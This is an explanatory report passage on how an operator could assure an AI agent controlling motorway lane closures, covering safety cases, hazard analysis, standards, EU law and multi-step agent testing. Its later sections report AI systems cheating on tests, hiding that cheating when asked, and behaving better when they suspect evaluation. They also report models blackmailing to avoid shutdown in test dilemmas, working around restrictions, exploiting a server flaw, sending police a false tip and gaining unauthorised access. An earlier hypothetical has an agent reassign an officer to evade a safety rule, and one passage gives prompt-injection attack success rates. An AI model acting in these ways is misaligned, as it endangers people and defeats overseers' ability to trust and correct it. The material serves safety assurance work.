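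Restarting from nothing would be too strict if there is good evidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's record can count towards the new one. In their example, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it was as safe as a human driver. If the developers were 99 per cent confident that the new version was no worse, they would need another 19 million miles to support the same claim for it. If they were 80 per cent confident, they would need about 170 million, more than the old version had needed. The requirement rises because the old record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the developers are confident the new version is no worse.

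For the control-room agent, the same assumptions give about one extra year at 99 per cent confidence and nine to ten extra years at 80 per cent. A supplier that updates the model every three months would never complete the required time, even with 99 per cent confidence each time, because each update would add about a year.

The operator could update the model less often, but an old model may have known faults, and it would be perverse to leave them in place to protect a statistic. The operator could also expand the agent's authority gradually, perhaps starting with overnight closures on one motorway. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a system starts with limited use and safe operation at each stage justifies somewhat more use at the next. This limits the damage a bad system can do while evidence accumulates, but the operator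 still needs a reason to allow the first closures.

Waymo faces the same problem with each new version of its software. Before releasing a version, it uses a structured argument called a safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough. It doesn't rely on its crash record for this decision, and describes that record as "retrospective validation".

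## The safety case: arguing before deployment that an agent is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The control-room agent needs one because testing alone would take too long. A safety case adds other reasons for confidence, such as how the agent works, which equipment it can control and what happens when it fails.

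Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

### From a top claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the agent is safe enough to close and reopen lanes at night". The context defines the terms of the claim, including the version of the agent, the roads, the tools the agent may use and the level of risk that counts as safe enough. The writers then split the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record.

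A safety case also has to include an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no connecting argument. Readers can see the test results but not why the results should reassure them.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, one common format, claims appear as boxes called goals, with the evidence at the bottom.

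Whether a safety case succeeds can depend on its top claim. Before England's motorway operator converted more hard shoulders into permanent lanes, it predicted that the risk from vehicles stopping in a live lane outside peak hours would rise by 216 per cent, while total risk would fall by 18 per cent. These figures supported a claim that the road would be safer overall, but contradicted any claim that it would be safer for people who broke down off-peak. In *All lane running* (2016), the House of Commons Transport Committee objected that the overall improvement did not justify such a large increase in one hazard.

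### Finding the hazards

A safety case can cover only the hazards its writers have thought of, so they look for hazards first. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, is useful for an agent because it can find accidents in which every component works as specified. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and, for each command, ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous.

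| What happens to "reopen lane" | An example of when it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The agent gives the command | A broken-down car is still in the lane, because the agent has confused two incidents. |
| The agent withholds it | The lane is clear, but the queue is growing back towards a bend where drivers arrive at full speed. |
| The agent gives it too early | The car has gone, but an officer is still collecting cones. |
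| The agent gives it too late | Drivers have seen an empty lane under a Red X for so long that some have started using it. |
| The agent gives it out of order | The agent raises the speed limit first, so traffic passes the officer at 70 mph. |
| Only part of it takes effect | One overhead sign clears and the next still shows a Red X, so drivers enter the lane and swerve out again. |

Analysts next ask how each dangerous case could happen. The agent might reopen a lane with a car in it because the camera feed has frozen on an earlier image, or because a driver's message was about a different junction. Analysts turn the answers into requirements, such as "the agent must not reopen a lane if the latest image is more than ten seconds old". The row on withholding the command is just as important, because an agent that never reopened a lane would meet that requirement.

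*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a team that applied STPA to two machine-learning systems, one monitoring drug prescriptions and one recognising faces for the criminal justice system. The team found previously unrecognised hazards in both, which shows that the method is useful but not that it finds every hazard.

### When the agent makes its own plans

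STPA starts from a list of commands, and an agent that makes its own plans can combine them in ways the analysts never considered. Five kinds of command can form 625 different sequences of four and nearly 10 million sequences of ten, without counting differences in lane, traffic or weather.

Suppose a rule forbids the agent from reopening a lane while an officer is assigned to the incident. To restore traffic sooner, the agent assigns the officer to another breakdown. The system now lists nobody at the scene, so the agent reopens the lane while the officer is still walking back to the patrol car. Reassigning an officer and reopening a lane with nobody assigned to it are both normally safe, so an analyst who checked the two commands separately could have approved both.

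Analysts can avoid examining every plan by working backwards from the hazard. The agent can let traffic into a closed lane only by giving the reopening command, so they can concentrate on what must be true when it does, such as that the officer has reported from inside the patrol car. This method works less well for hazards that the agent can create in many ways, such as a dangerous queue. It fails if the agent has a general tool, such as permission to write and run its own code, because there is then no complete list of commands to analyse.

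### A short safety case and three doubts

One hazard in the table leads to the claim "the agent does not reopen a lane with a stopped vehicle in it". In this invented example, the context is one version of the agent on 40 miles of motorway with full camera coverage, and a motorcycle counts as a vehicle.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent never reopens a lane until a camera check has found it empty. | In 5,000 simulated incidents, the logs show no reopening without the check. |
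| The camera check never misses a stopped vehicle. | The check found the vehicle in all 3,000 test images. |
| No vehicle stops in the lane between the check and the reopening. | The Red X keeps traffic out, and the lane reopens within ten seconds of the check. |

If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim must be true. But confidence in the whole argument can be much lower than confidence in each part. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each sub-claim may be only 85 per cent confident that all three are true.

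A defeater is engineers' term for a doubt that could undermine a step in the argument. For example, a reviewer might object that the supplier wrote all 5,000 simulated incidents, and that none included a message telling the agent that the camera was faulty and it should skip the check. Even if the logs are accurate, they don't show how the agent would respond to such a message. The operator could add tests with hostile messages, or install separate software that blocks any reopening without a check.

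The reviewer might also find that the 3,000 test images came from the same cameras and nights as the images used to train the check, so the perfect score probably overstates its accuracy. Suppose the operator repeats the test with new images and the check misses six vehicles out of 3,000, or one in 500. The sub-claim that it never misses a vehicle is then false. If the agent runs 20,000 checks a year and a vehicle is still in the lane in one of every 200, the agent will reopen a lane with a vehicle in it about once every five years. The operator can improve the check or replace the top claim with a limit of one such reopening per 100,000 checks.

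The third doubt is that drivers sometimes ignore a Red X. One of them could break down in the closed lane eight seconds after the check, and the agent would then reopen the lane with a car in it. The operator could keep the check running until the signs change, which would shorten the gap between check and reopening but not eliminate it. The safety case should record the remaining risk and name the person who accepted it.

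### Methods made for AI

The University of York has published two methods that cover different parts of such a system. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021), by Richard Hawkins and colleagues, deals with a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS suits the camera check well, because the developers can choose the images and measure how many vehicles it misses in rain. It does not suit the language model well, because the motorway operator did not choose the model's training data and could not inspect all of it.

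SACE (2022), York's method for whole autonomous systems, starts from where the system operates and the dangerous situations that could arise there. It also covers what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. The control-room agent, for example, might be assured for ordinary breakdowns but receive an alert about an aircraft that has landed on the carriageway. Its safety case would need to show that it recognises such an event as outside its limits and calls an operator.

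*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods with an ethical argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Under this approach, a safety case must cover who benefits from the system and who bears its risks, as well as whether it works. In the control-room example, drivers gain most from a quick reopening, while the traffic officer bears much of the risk. An average over all road users would hide this difference.

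Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet understand a machine-learning system well enough to be highly confident in it. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that catch its mistakes. They recognise that these systems may need AI too. For example, a guard that blocks dangerous lane reopenings must detect whether there is a car in the lane, which may require AI. They suggest using different kinds of sensor and several layers of protection, so that no single detector has to be right every time.

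*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the problem that AI changes after approval. After reviewing 112 studies, Lee and colleagues recommend making claims with explicit conditions and updating the safety case whenever the system changes. The operator would claim only that the agent is safe while it runs a particular model with particular tools. If the company hosting the model replaced it, the claim would lapse until someone had checked the new one. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so it is still unclear how well the approach would work where a mistake can kill.

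Feakins and colleagues complain that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly base their safety cases on having tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. Aviation engineers also point to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to show what they did about each hazard during training, before release and afterwards.

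A motorway operator that buys a model didn't make those training decisions, so it would have to get the evidence from the developer. Even a good safety case from the developer might not help much. One influential framework for frontier AI focuses on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so a model could satisfy it and still be unfit to control traffic in a single lane.

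### A driverless train in Germany

The German project safe.trAIn shows how much work a narrower AI system requires. Siemens and its partners wanted a driverless regional train to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track. They aimed for it to be as good overall as a driver, and translated this into a target of missing no more than about 1 per cent of obstacles (Zeller, 2025, *safe.trAIn*). They set the target per obstacle rather than per hour because regional trains rarely meet obstacles.

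By the 3/n rule, the system would have to detect about 300 obstacles without a miss to support that target with 95 per cent confidence. Trains meet obstacles too rarely for the team to wait for that many, so the project used both real and simulated data. The result therefore depends on how closely the test scenarios resemble a real railway.

The safety case had five "pillars": testing, a controlled development process, a design with backups, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, and monitoring in service. The train would combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and use both AI and conventional software to detect objects. A monitor looked for things the designers had not included, and in one example correctly picked out a shopping trolley.

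As part of the work on understanding the system, the team examined whether an AI model had learned the concepts of a vehicle on the rails and a person on the rails. Both concepts received identical scores, which suggested that the model was responding to something common to both scenes, perhaps the track. Such a model might pass ordinary tests and then fail to detect a person in an unusual setting.

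The team intended each pillar to make up for weaknesses in the others. This is sensible if the weaknesses are different, but thick fog could affect the cameras and the lidar together, and the tests might contain too little fog to reveal the problem. Zeller also acknowledges that no generally accepted way exists to show that AI meets a safety integrity level. In his slide on machine-learning measurements, he asks whether they are really evidence, and for what.

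The control-room agent would be harder to assure than the train's detector, because the agent has many tasks instead of one and no action that is always safe. A train can usually brake when a detection is uncertain, but leaving a lane closed can also cause a crash.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

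Psychologists have good evidence for the general tendency. In an experiment published in 1960, Peter Wason asked 29 students to discover a rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many students tried only sets that fitted their first guess, and just six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. However, these were students solving a puzzle, not engineers whose work a regulator would check.

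The best-known example from engineering is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk. This is strong evidence that a safety case can create false confidence. It doesn't show that the aircraft would have been safer without a safety case, because people might then not have looked for the hazards at all.

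Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

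Their reply describes good practice fairly, but it has the same weakness as some defences of zero-harm policies. If every biased safety case counts as badly made, no example can count against the method. An operator could check for bias by paying a separate team to challenge the agent's safety case, and counting the serious doubts its authors had missed. If there were many, the authors would need to look harder for defeaters, and the operator would have good reason to delay the launch.

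### What the functional-safety standards ask

Functional safety concerns equipment whose correct operation keeps people safe. IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse the hazards, assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function, and develop the software by methods strict enough for that level. They must trace each requirement through the design to the code and to a test. EN 50716 (2023) takes the same approach to railway software, in signalling and on trains. For critical software, it requires the people who check the code to have some independence from those who write it.

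An engineer can trace the rule "never reopen without a clear camera check" to particular lines in an ordinary program, but not in a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Engineers also measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but running every line of the software that operates a language model would reveal very little about which commands the model might give. The same alert may also produce different commands on different nights.

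The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry concerns software that responds to its own faults and long predates language-model agents, so it doesn't settle whether such agents are acceptable. EN 50716 doesn't settle the question for trains either. More than a year after its publication, Zeller reported that the railways still had no safety standard for AI-based perception.

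TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can assure the simplest class with existing standards and the middle class with additional methods, but no known set of methods is enough for the hardest class. A language model that plans its own actions probably belongs in the hardest class.

The report also takes into account how the AI is used, with the strictest requirements when AI makes decisions within a safety function and much lighter ones when other equipment prevents it from affecting safety. An operator could therefore make the agent easier to assure by reducing its authority, without changing the model. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this work into requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, and a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

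### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The Act doesn't apply to England's motorways, but it would matter to a supplier that also sold the agent to a Dutch or German road authority.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for aspects of efficiency or convenience unrelated to safety does not qualify. A supplier couldn't avoid the rules by marketing the control-room agent as a tool for smoother traffic, because a mistaken reopening could kill someone.

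The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which gives examples from its draft guidelines, classes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. How an agent that only advises would be classed is less clear. In the electricity grid examples, a system that detects anomalies to support operators' decisions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for operators to check is not.

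According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines class a system as high-risk only if the organisation using it is also a "critical entity", a status that governments give to providers of essential services. The same agent could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway but not on a private toll road whose owner lacks that status, although a car stopped in a live lane is equally dangerous on both.

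The Act's list of critical infrastructure doesn't include rail or air traffic. AI in trains, cars and some aircraft can still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but most of the Act's duties don't apply to these products directly. Instead, EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each industry. An agent that dispatches trains could therefore face different obligations from one that closes motorway lanes.

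The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk road system to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, and document how it works. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The supplier can generally assess its own compliance. The Act doesn't require a safety case by name or set a maximum failure rate. The supplier must reduce risks and judge the remaining risk acceptable, so the standard is tolerable risk rather than zero harm.

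These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI in road traffic management | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI for public authorities, already in service when the rules start to apply | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in service have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model in a road operator's agent might well count as such a change. By October 2026, only one of the standards meant to help suppliers comply had appeared, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

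### The top claim under a zero-harm commitment

If the supplier promised that the agent itself would harm nobody, the top claim would have to be something like "In every situation it meets, no command the agent gives or withholds will cause anyone's death or injury." The context could limit the claim to certain roads, but not to an acceptable rate of harm.

To support the claim, a safety case would need a sub-claim for every hazard, and another that the list of hazards was complete. No finite search can establish that the list is complete, because analysts may have missed a hazard that nobody has encountered. Tests can't show that the known hazards pose no risk either. Even if the 5,000 simulated incidents were perfectly realistic and the agent handled all of them without failure, it could still fail in about one incident in 1,700.

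Removing the agent's ability to create a particular hazard could achieve the zero target for that hazard. For example, an agent that cannot reopen lanes cannot reopen one with a car in it. But a person would then have to reopen the lane and could make the same mistake, and the agent could still cause a crash by failing to close a lane.

They could also try to prove that the software never sends the reopening command unless the camera check reports an empty lane. A proof can cover every possible input, including messages no tester has thought of. But it would not show that the lane was empty, because the camera check can miss a car.

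## Testing what an agent does over many steps

An agent can pass a test of each action and still fail a long task, because small chances of error add up. If it gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right, it completes about 95 per cent of 50-step tasks without a mistake. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks many times, and even then the results may not hold on a real road.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a component

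The camera check in the safety case only reports whether the lane is empty. Testers show it an image and compare its answer with the correct one. A wrong answer on one image does not affect the next test.

The control-room agent can give different commands in response to the same alert, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. On one run it checks the camera and closes the lane, and on the next it sends a patrol first.

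An agent's mistakes carry forward. If it notes down the wrong junction at step 3, it may check the wrong camera at step 10 and reopen the wrong lane at step 40, although each later step makes sense given the note. Its commands also change the situations it faces. Closing a lane with a Red X signal creates a queue, which may need a lower speed limit further back. An agent that closes the lane early will face different traffic ten minutes later from one that closes it late, so testers can't prepare one fixed list of inputs that suits both.

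### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is p^n. For 50 steps at 99.9 per cent, that is 0.999^50, or about 0.951. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 incidents a year and each takes 50 steps, counting every message it reads and every camera it checks. About 2,400 incidents a year would then contain at least one mistake. Many of these would be harmless, such as a misspelt place name in the log. To keep mistakes to one incident in 10,000, the agent could make only about one error in every 500,000 steps.

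If the agent notices and corrects nine errors out of ten before they matter, the share of incidents with an uncorrected error falls from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This works only for errors that the agent can undo in time. It can remove a needless Red X a minute later, but if it reopens a lane beside an officer, a vehicle may hit the officer before the agent closes the lane again.

Errors are often not independent. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right makes about 50 errors in 1,000 incidents of 50 steps each. If the errors are independent, they affect about 49 incidents. If they come in groups of ten, because one misread image causes errors in later steps, they affect only five, and the success rate is 99.5 per cent instead of 95. However, those five incidents go badly wrong, and checking the same image again won't help.

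Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. If neighbouring control rooms shared a log, one agent's shortcut could spread in the same way, and tests of a single agent would not reveal the spread.

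### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that handles an incident correctly 95 per cent of the time has only about a 66 per cent chance of handling it correctly eight times in a row (0.95^8). Researchers call the chance of success in all k runs pass^k, and the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70 per cent of the time. In three attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

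The first number, pass@k, is useful when a person can choose the best of several answers, as with computer code. A motorway operator needs the second number, because each breakdown happens once and the agent's first attempt takes effect on the road. A supplier that quotes only pass@k is reporting how its agent performs when only the best of several attempts counts.

Two quite different agents can also have the same average of 95 per cent. One gets every incident right 95 per cent of the time, while the other always gets 19 incidents out of 20 right and always gets the twentieth wrong. If testers run each incident eight times, the first agent gets all eight runs right on about 66 per cent of incidents and the second on 95 per cent. The second agent's fault is easier to find because any run of that incident reveals it. Testers need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that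 appears in one run out of 20.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that researchers too often base a success rate on a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. For an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials, *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a 2.2 per cent chance of eight successes in a row, because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of the ten trials contains no failures. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, the chance is 0.8^8, or 17 per cent. The counting method is right on average over many sets of trials, but a single set of ten is too small for a dependable estimate.

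Two successful runs can also differ in ways that matter on a motorway. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar resources each time. It gives the example of an agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request. In the control room, an agent that needed 47 calls to close a lane might close it only after a lorry had hit the car.

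### A test programme for the control room

The motorway operator could start by replaying past incidents. Testers give the agent the alerts, images and messages from, say, 2,000 real breakdowns and see what it would have done. A pass shows that the agent responds sensibly to the kinds of incident this motorway has already had. But a recording can't react to the agent. If the agent sets a Red X two minutes sooner than the human operator did, the recorded images still show traffic in the lane. Replay therefore tests the agent's first decision well but its later decisions poorly.

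When an agent closes a lane in a simulated road network, the simulated drivers merge, queue and take the diversion, so testers can see whether the agent's later commands deal with the consequences of its earlier ones. A pass shows that the whole sequence works if real drivers behave like the simulated ones. If every simulated driver obeys the Red X, the test doesn't show what would happen when a drunk driver ignores it.

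Testers can also generate rare cases, such as two identical white vans that break down a mile apart on the same night. Even if the agent handles them all, the results don't give a failure rate for the road, and the operator can't apply the 3/n rule, because the testers deliberately looked for hard cases.

Testers also simulate sensor faults by freezing a camera image, delaying the radar alerts or swapping the labels on two cameras. A pass shows that the agent can cope with those particular faults, perhaps by leaving the Red X in place and calling an operator. A frozen image is a harder test than a blank screen because it looks like a working camera's view of a quiet road.

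Orders can also conflict. For example, a supervisor might tell the agent to reopen a lane before the morning rush while the officer at the scene reports debris. The agent passes if it follows the priorities it has been given and asks when they don't settle the matter. The operator has to decide whose order takes priority before anyone can mark the test, and may find that it has no rule for this.

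Finally, testers can put hostile text in the message feed, such as a false report that the camera is faulty. A pass shows only that the agent resists the wordings they tried. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, security company Gray Swan's public record of AI safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people attacked AI models. Attacks succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. Even at the lower rate, someone who sent 231 messages would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent.

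### Why nobody can list every situation

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests includes. Suppose testers describe a breakdown by ten factors, such as the weather, the lane and the amount of traffic, each with five possible values. That makes 9.8 million combinations. If each takes a minute to simulate, running them all once on 100 copies of the simulator would take 68 days, and running each one 50 times would take more than nine years. With five more factors, running them all once would take 580 years.

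Testers can save time by covering every pair of values, which takes only a few dozen well-chosen tests, instead of every combination. These tests would find a fault that appears whenever fog coincides with a stopped motorcycle, but could easily miss one that also requires an officer on foot.

Even a full count would include only the factors somebody had thought of. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, therefore divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. The most worrying situations are unknown and unsafe. Testers can find some of them, but they can't calculate how many remain.

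### Using language models to find rare cases

In October 2026, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander at the University of York used AI to search for edge cases (*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. They had already trained the robot on 15 million random layouts.

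One language model wrote new layouts, and a second criticised them so that the first could revise them. The researchers used two different models because a model reviewing its own work showed signs of confirmation bias. The robot then attempted each layout 50 times. If it succeeded in 45 attempts or fewer, collided more than 24 times or missed over a quarter of the tiles, the program prompted for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompted for something new. The process ran on a laptop.

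The team compared 512 of these language-model layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed the task in about 80 per cent of runs on the random layouts. On the language models' layouts it completed a smaller share and collided more often. The results suggested that the robot had difficulty with dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. In one such layout it collided 144 times in 50 runs. In a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, collisions fell to 89, but the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from 2 to 15.

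One of the robot's safety requirements was zero collisions. A test of such a requirement should look for a violation, and the search found one. But the language models mostly used the maximum number of obstacles and tended to place them in the same eight directions, so they covered less of the room than random placement did. Some layouts also broke the rules by having too many obstacles. Hodge and colleagues recommend random layouts for breadth and language models for difficult cases. They acknowledge that their method has no absolute measure of coverage.

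The experiment used one robot and stationary obstacles, a much simpler setting than a motorway. It also compared the language models only with random placement, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than other search methods. The approach could still suit the control-room agent, because language models can write realistic messages and reports as well as layouts. But if the same company's model both ran the agent and wrote the tests, the tests might miss the same things the agent does.

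### How agents performed in 2025 and 2026

*SimSkill* (2026) describes five systems that connect language models to traffic simulators, mainly to make the simulators easier to use. People describe a task in ordinary language, and the agent sets up and runs the simulation. *TrafficSimAgent* (2025) also controls individual parts of the traffic system, and its developers compared it with specialised methods for controlling signals. Before letting such an agent control real lanes, an operator would also need to know how often it creates a hazard, which ease of use and good signal timing don't reveal. ENYSE demonstrated two language models at Borlänge that resolved railway conflicts in under a minute, but their speed doesn't show whether their plans were right or how often they would create a hazard.

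Better evidence exists on whether agents cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results for 20 models, each tested on 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

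| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but small differences in the table may not, because the margins of error can be wide. The one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hostile text, while attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against one Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but it also sells private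 evaluations to developers.

None of this shows how often an agent would cheat on motorways. An agent under pressure to keep closures short might record a lane as clear without looking at it. If it did so in 0.8 per cent of 50,000 incidents a year, that would be 400 times a year. The real rate could be much lower or higher, because it depends on how often cheating would help the agent meet its target and how easily it could cheat.

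Cheating also makes other test results less reliable. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cyber security tasks and checked every run for cheating. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks without cheating. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

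Testers can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute found that five models tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs on its cyber security tests (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Most of them would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*), and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case either. So the control-room testers should judge each run by what happened on the simulated road, including the order of events. The order matters because a run can end with an open, empty lane even if the agent reopened it while an officer was still there.

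### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

If a supplier trains its agent on the operator's tests, or on similar ones, a high score may show only that the agent has learned those tests. Anthropic had this problem with a test that used fictional ethical dilemmas, in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on similar cases improved a model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

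Less direct training worked better. When the researchers taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. This suggests that good behaviour can carry over to new situations if a model learns something more general than the right answers. But Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated workplaces and still found frontier models taking harmful actions. The motorway operator should keep some test incidents hidden from the supplier, and replace them once the supplier has used them to fix the agent.

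An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. It might notice that simulated camera images look too clean, or that every traffic officer has the same name. In its own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, and called the effect "moderate", according to the Indian financial news site Upstox. Anthropic said the effect was not preventing the company from learning about important problems, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and observed the model's behaviour in pilot deployments.

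A small experiment in November 2026 found that a newer model's behaviour changed more when it was told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 per cent to 53.

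The work took a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison, so its author called it very tentative. The motorway operator could easily repeat it by running the same incidents with and without a line identifying them as a test. If the agent skipped the camera check in 7 per cent of the labelled runs and 34 per cent of the unlabelled runs, the operator couldn't trust the lower figure. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the agent might have recognised both sets as tests.

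### When tests reach the real world

Agents also sometimes take real actions during what their developers regard as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted forms it should not have, worked around restrictions on data and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

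The tasks it described in detail were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms, and had nothing to do with hacking. In most cases Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The control-room agent that reassigned an officer so it could reopen a lane did the same.

On 18 July, a Claude model that was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, more than two months later. The control-room agent would carry out about 44,000 interventions in that time, so a fault that took as long to become known could endanger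 many people first.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. It also suggested that clearer limits in the task instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. But Anthropic accepted that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on several layers of protection. This is sensible, because tired supervisors will also write imperfect instructions.

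More serious incidents became known earlier in the year, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents and missed a fourth. A later search of 481 million records found no others as severe.

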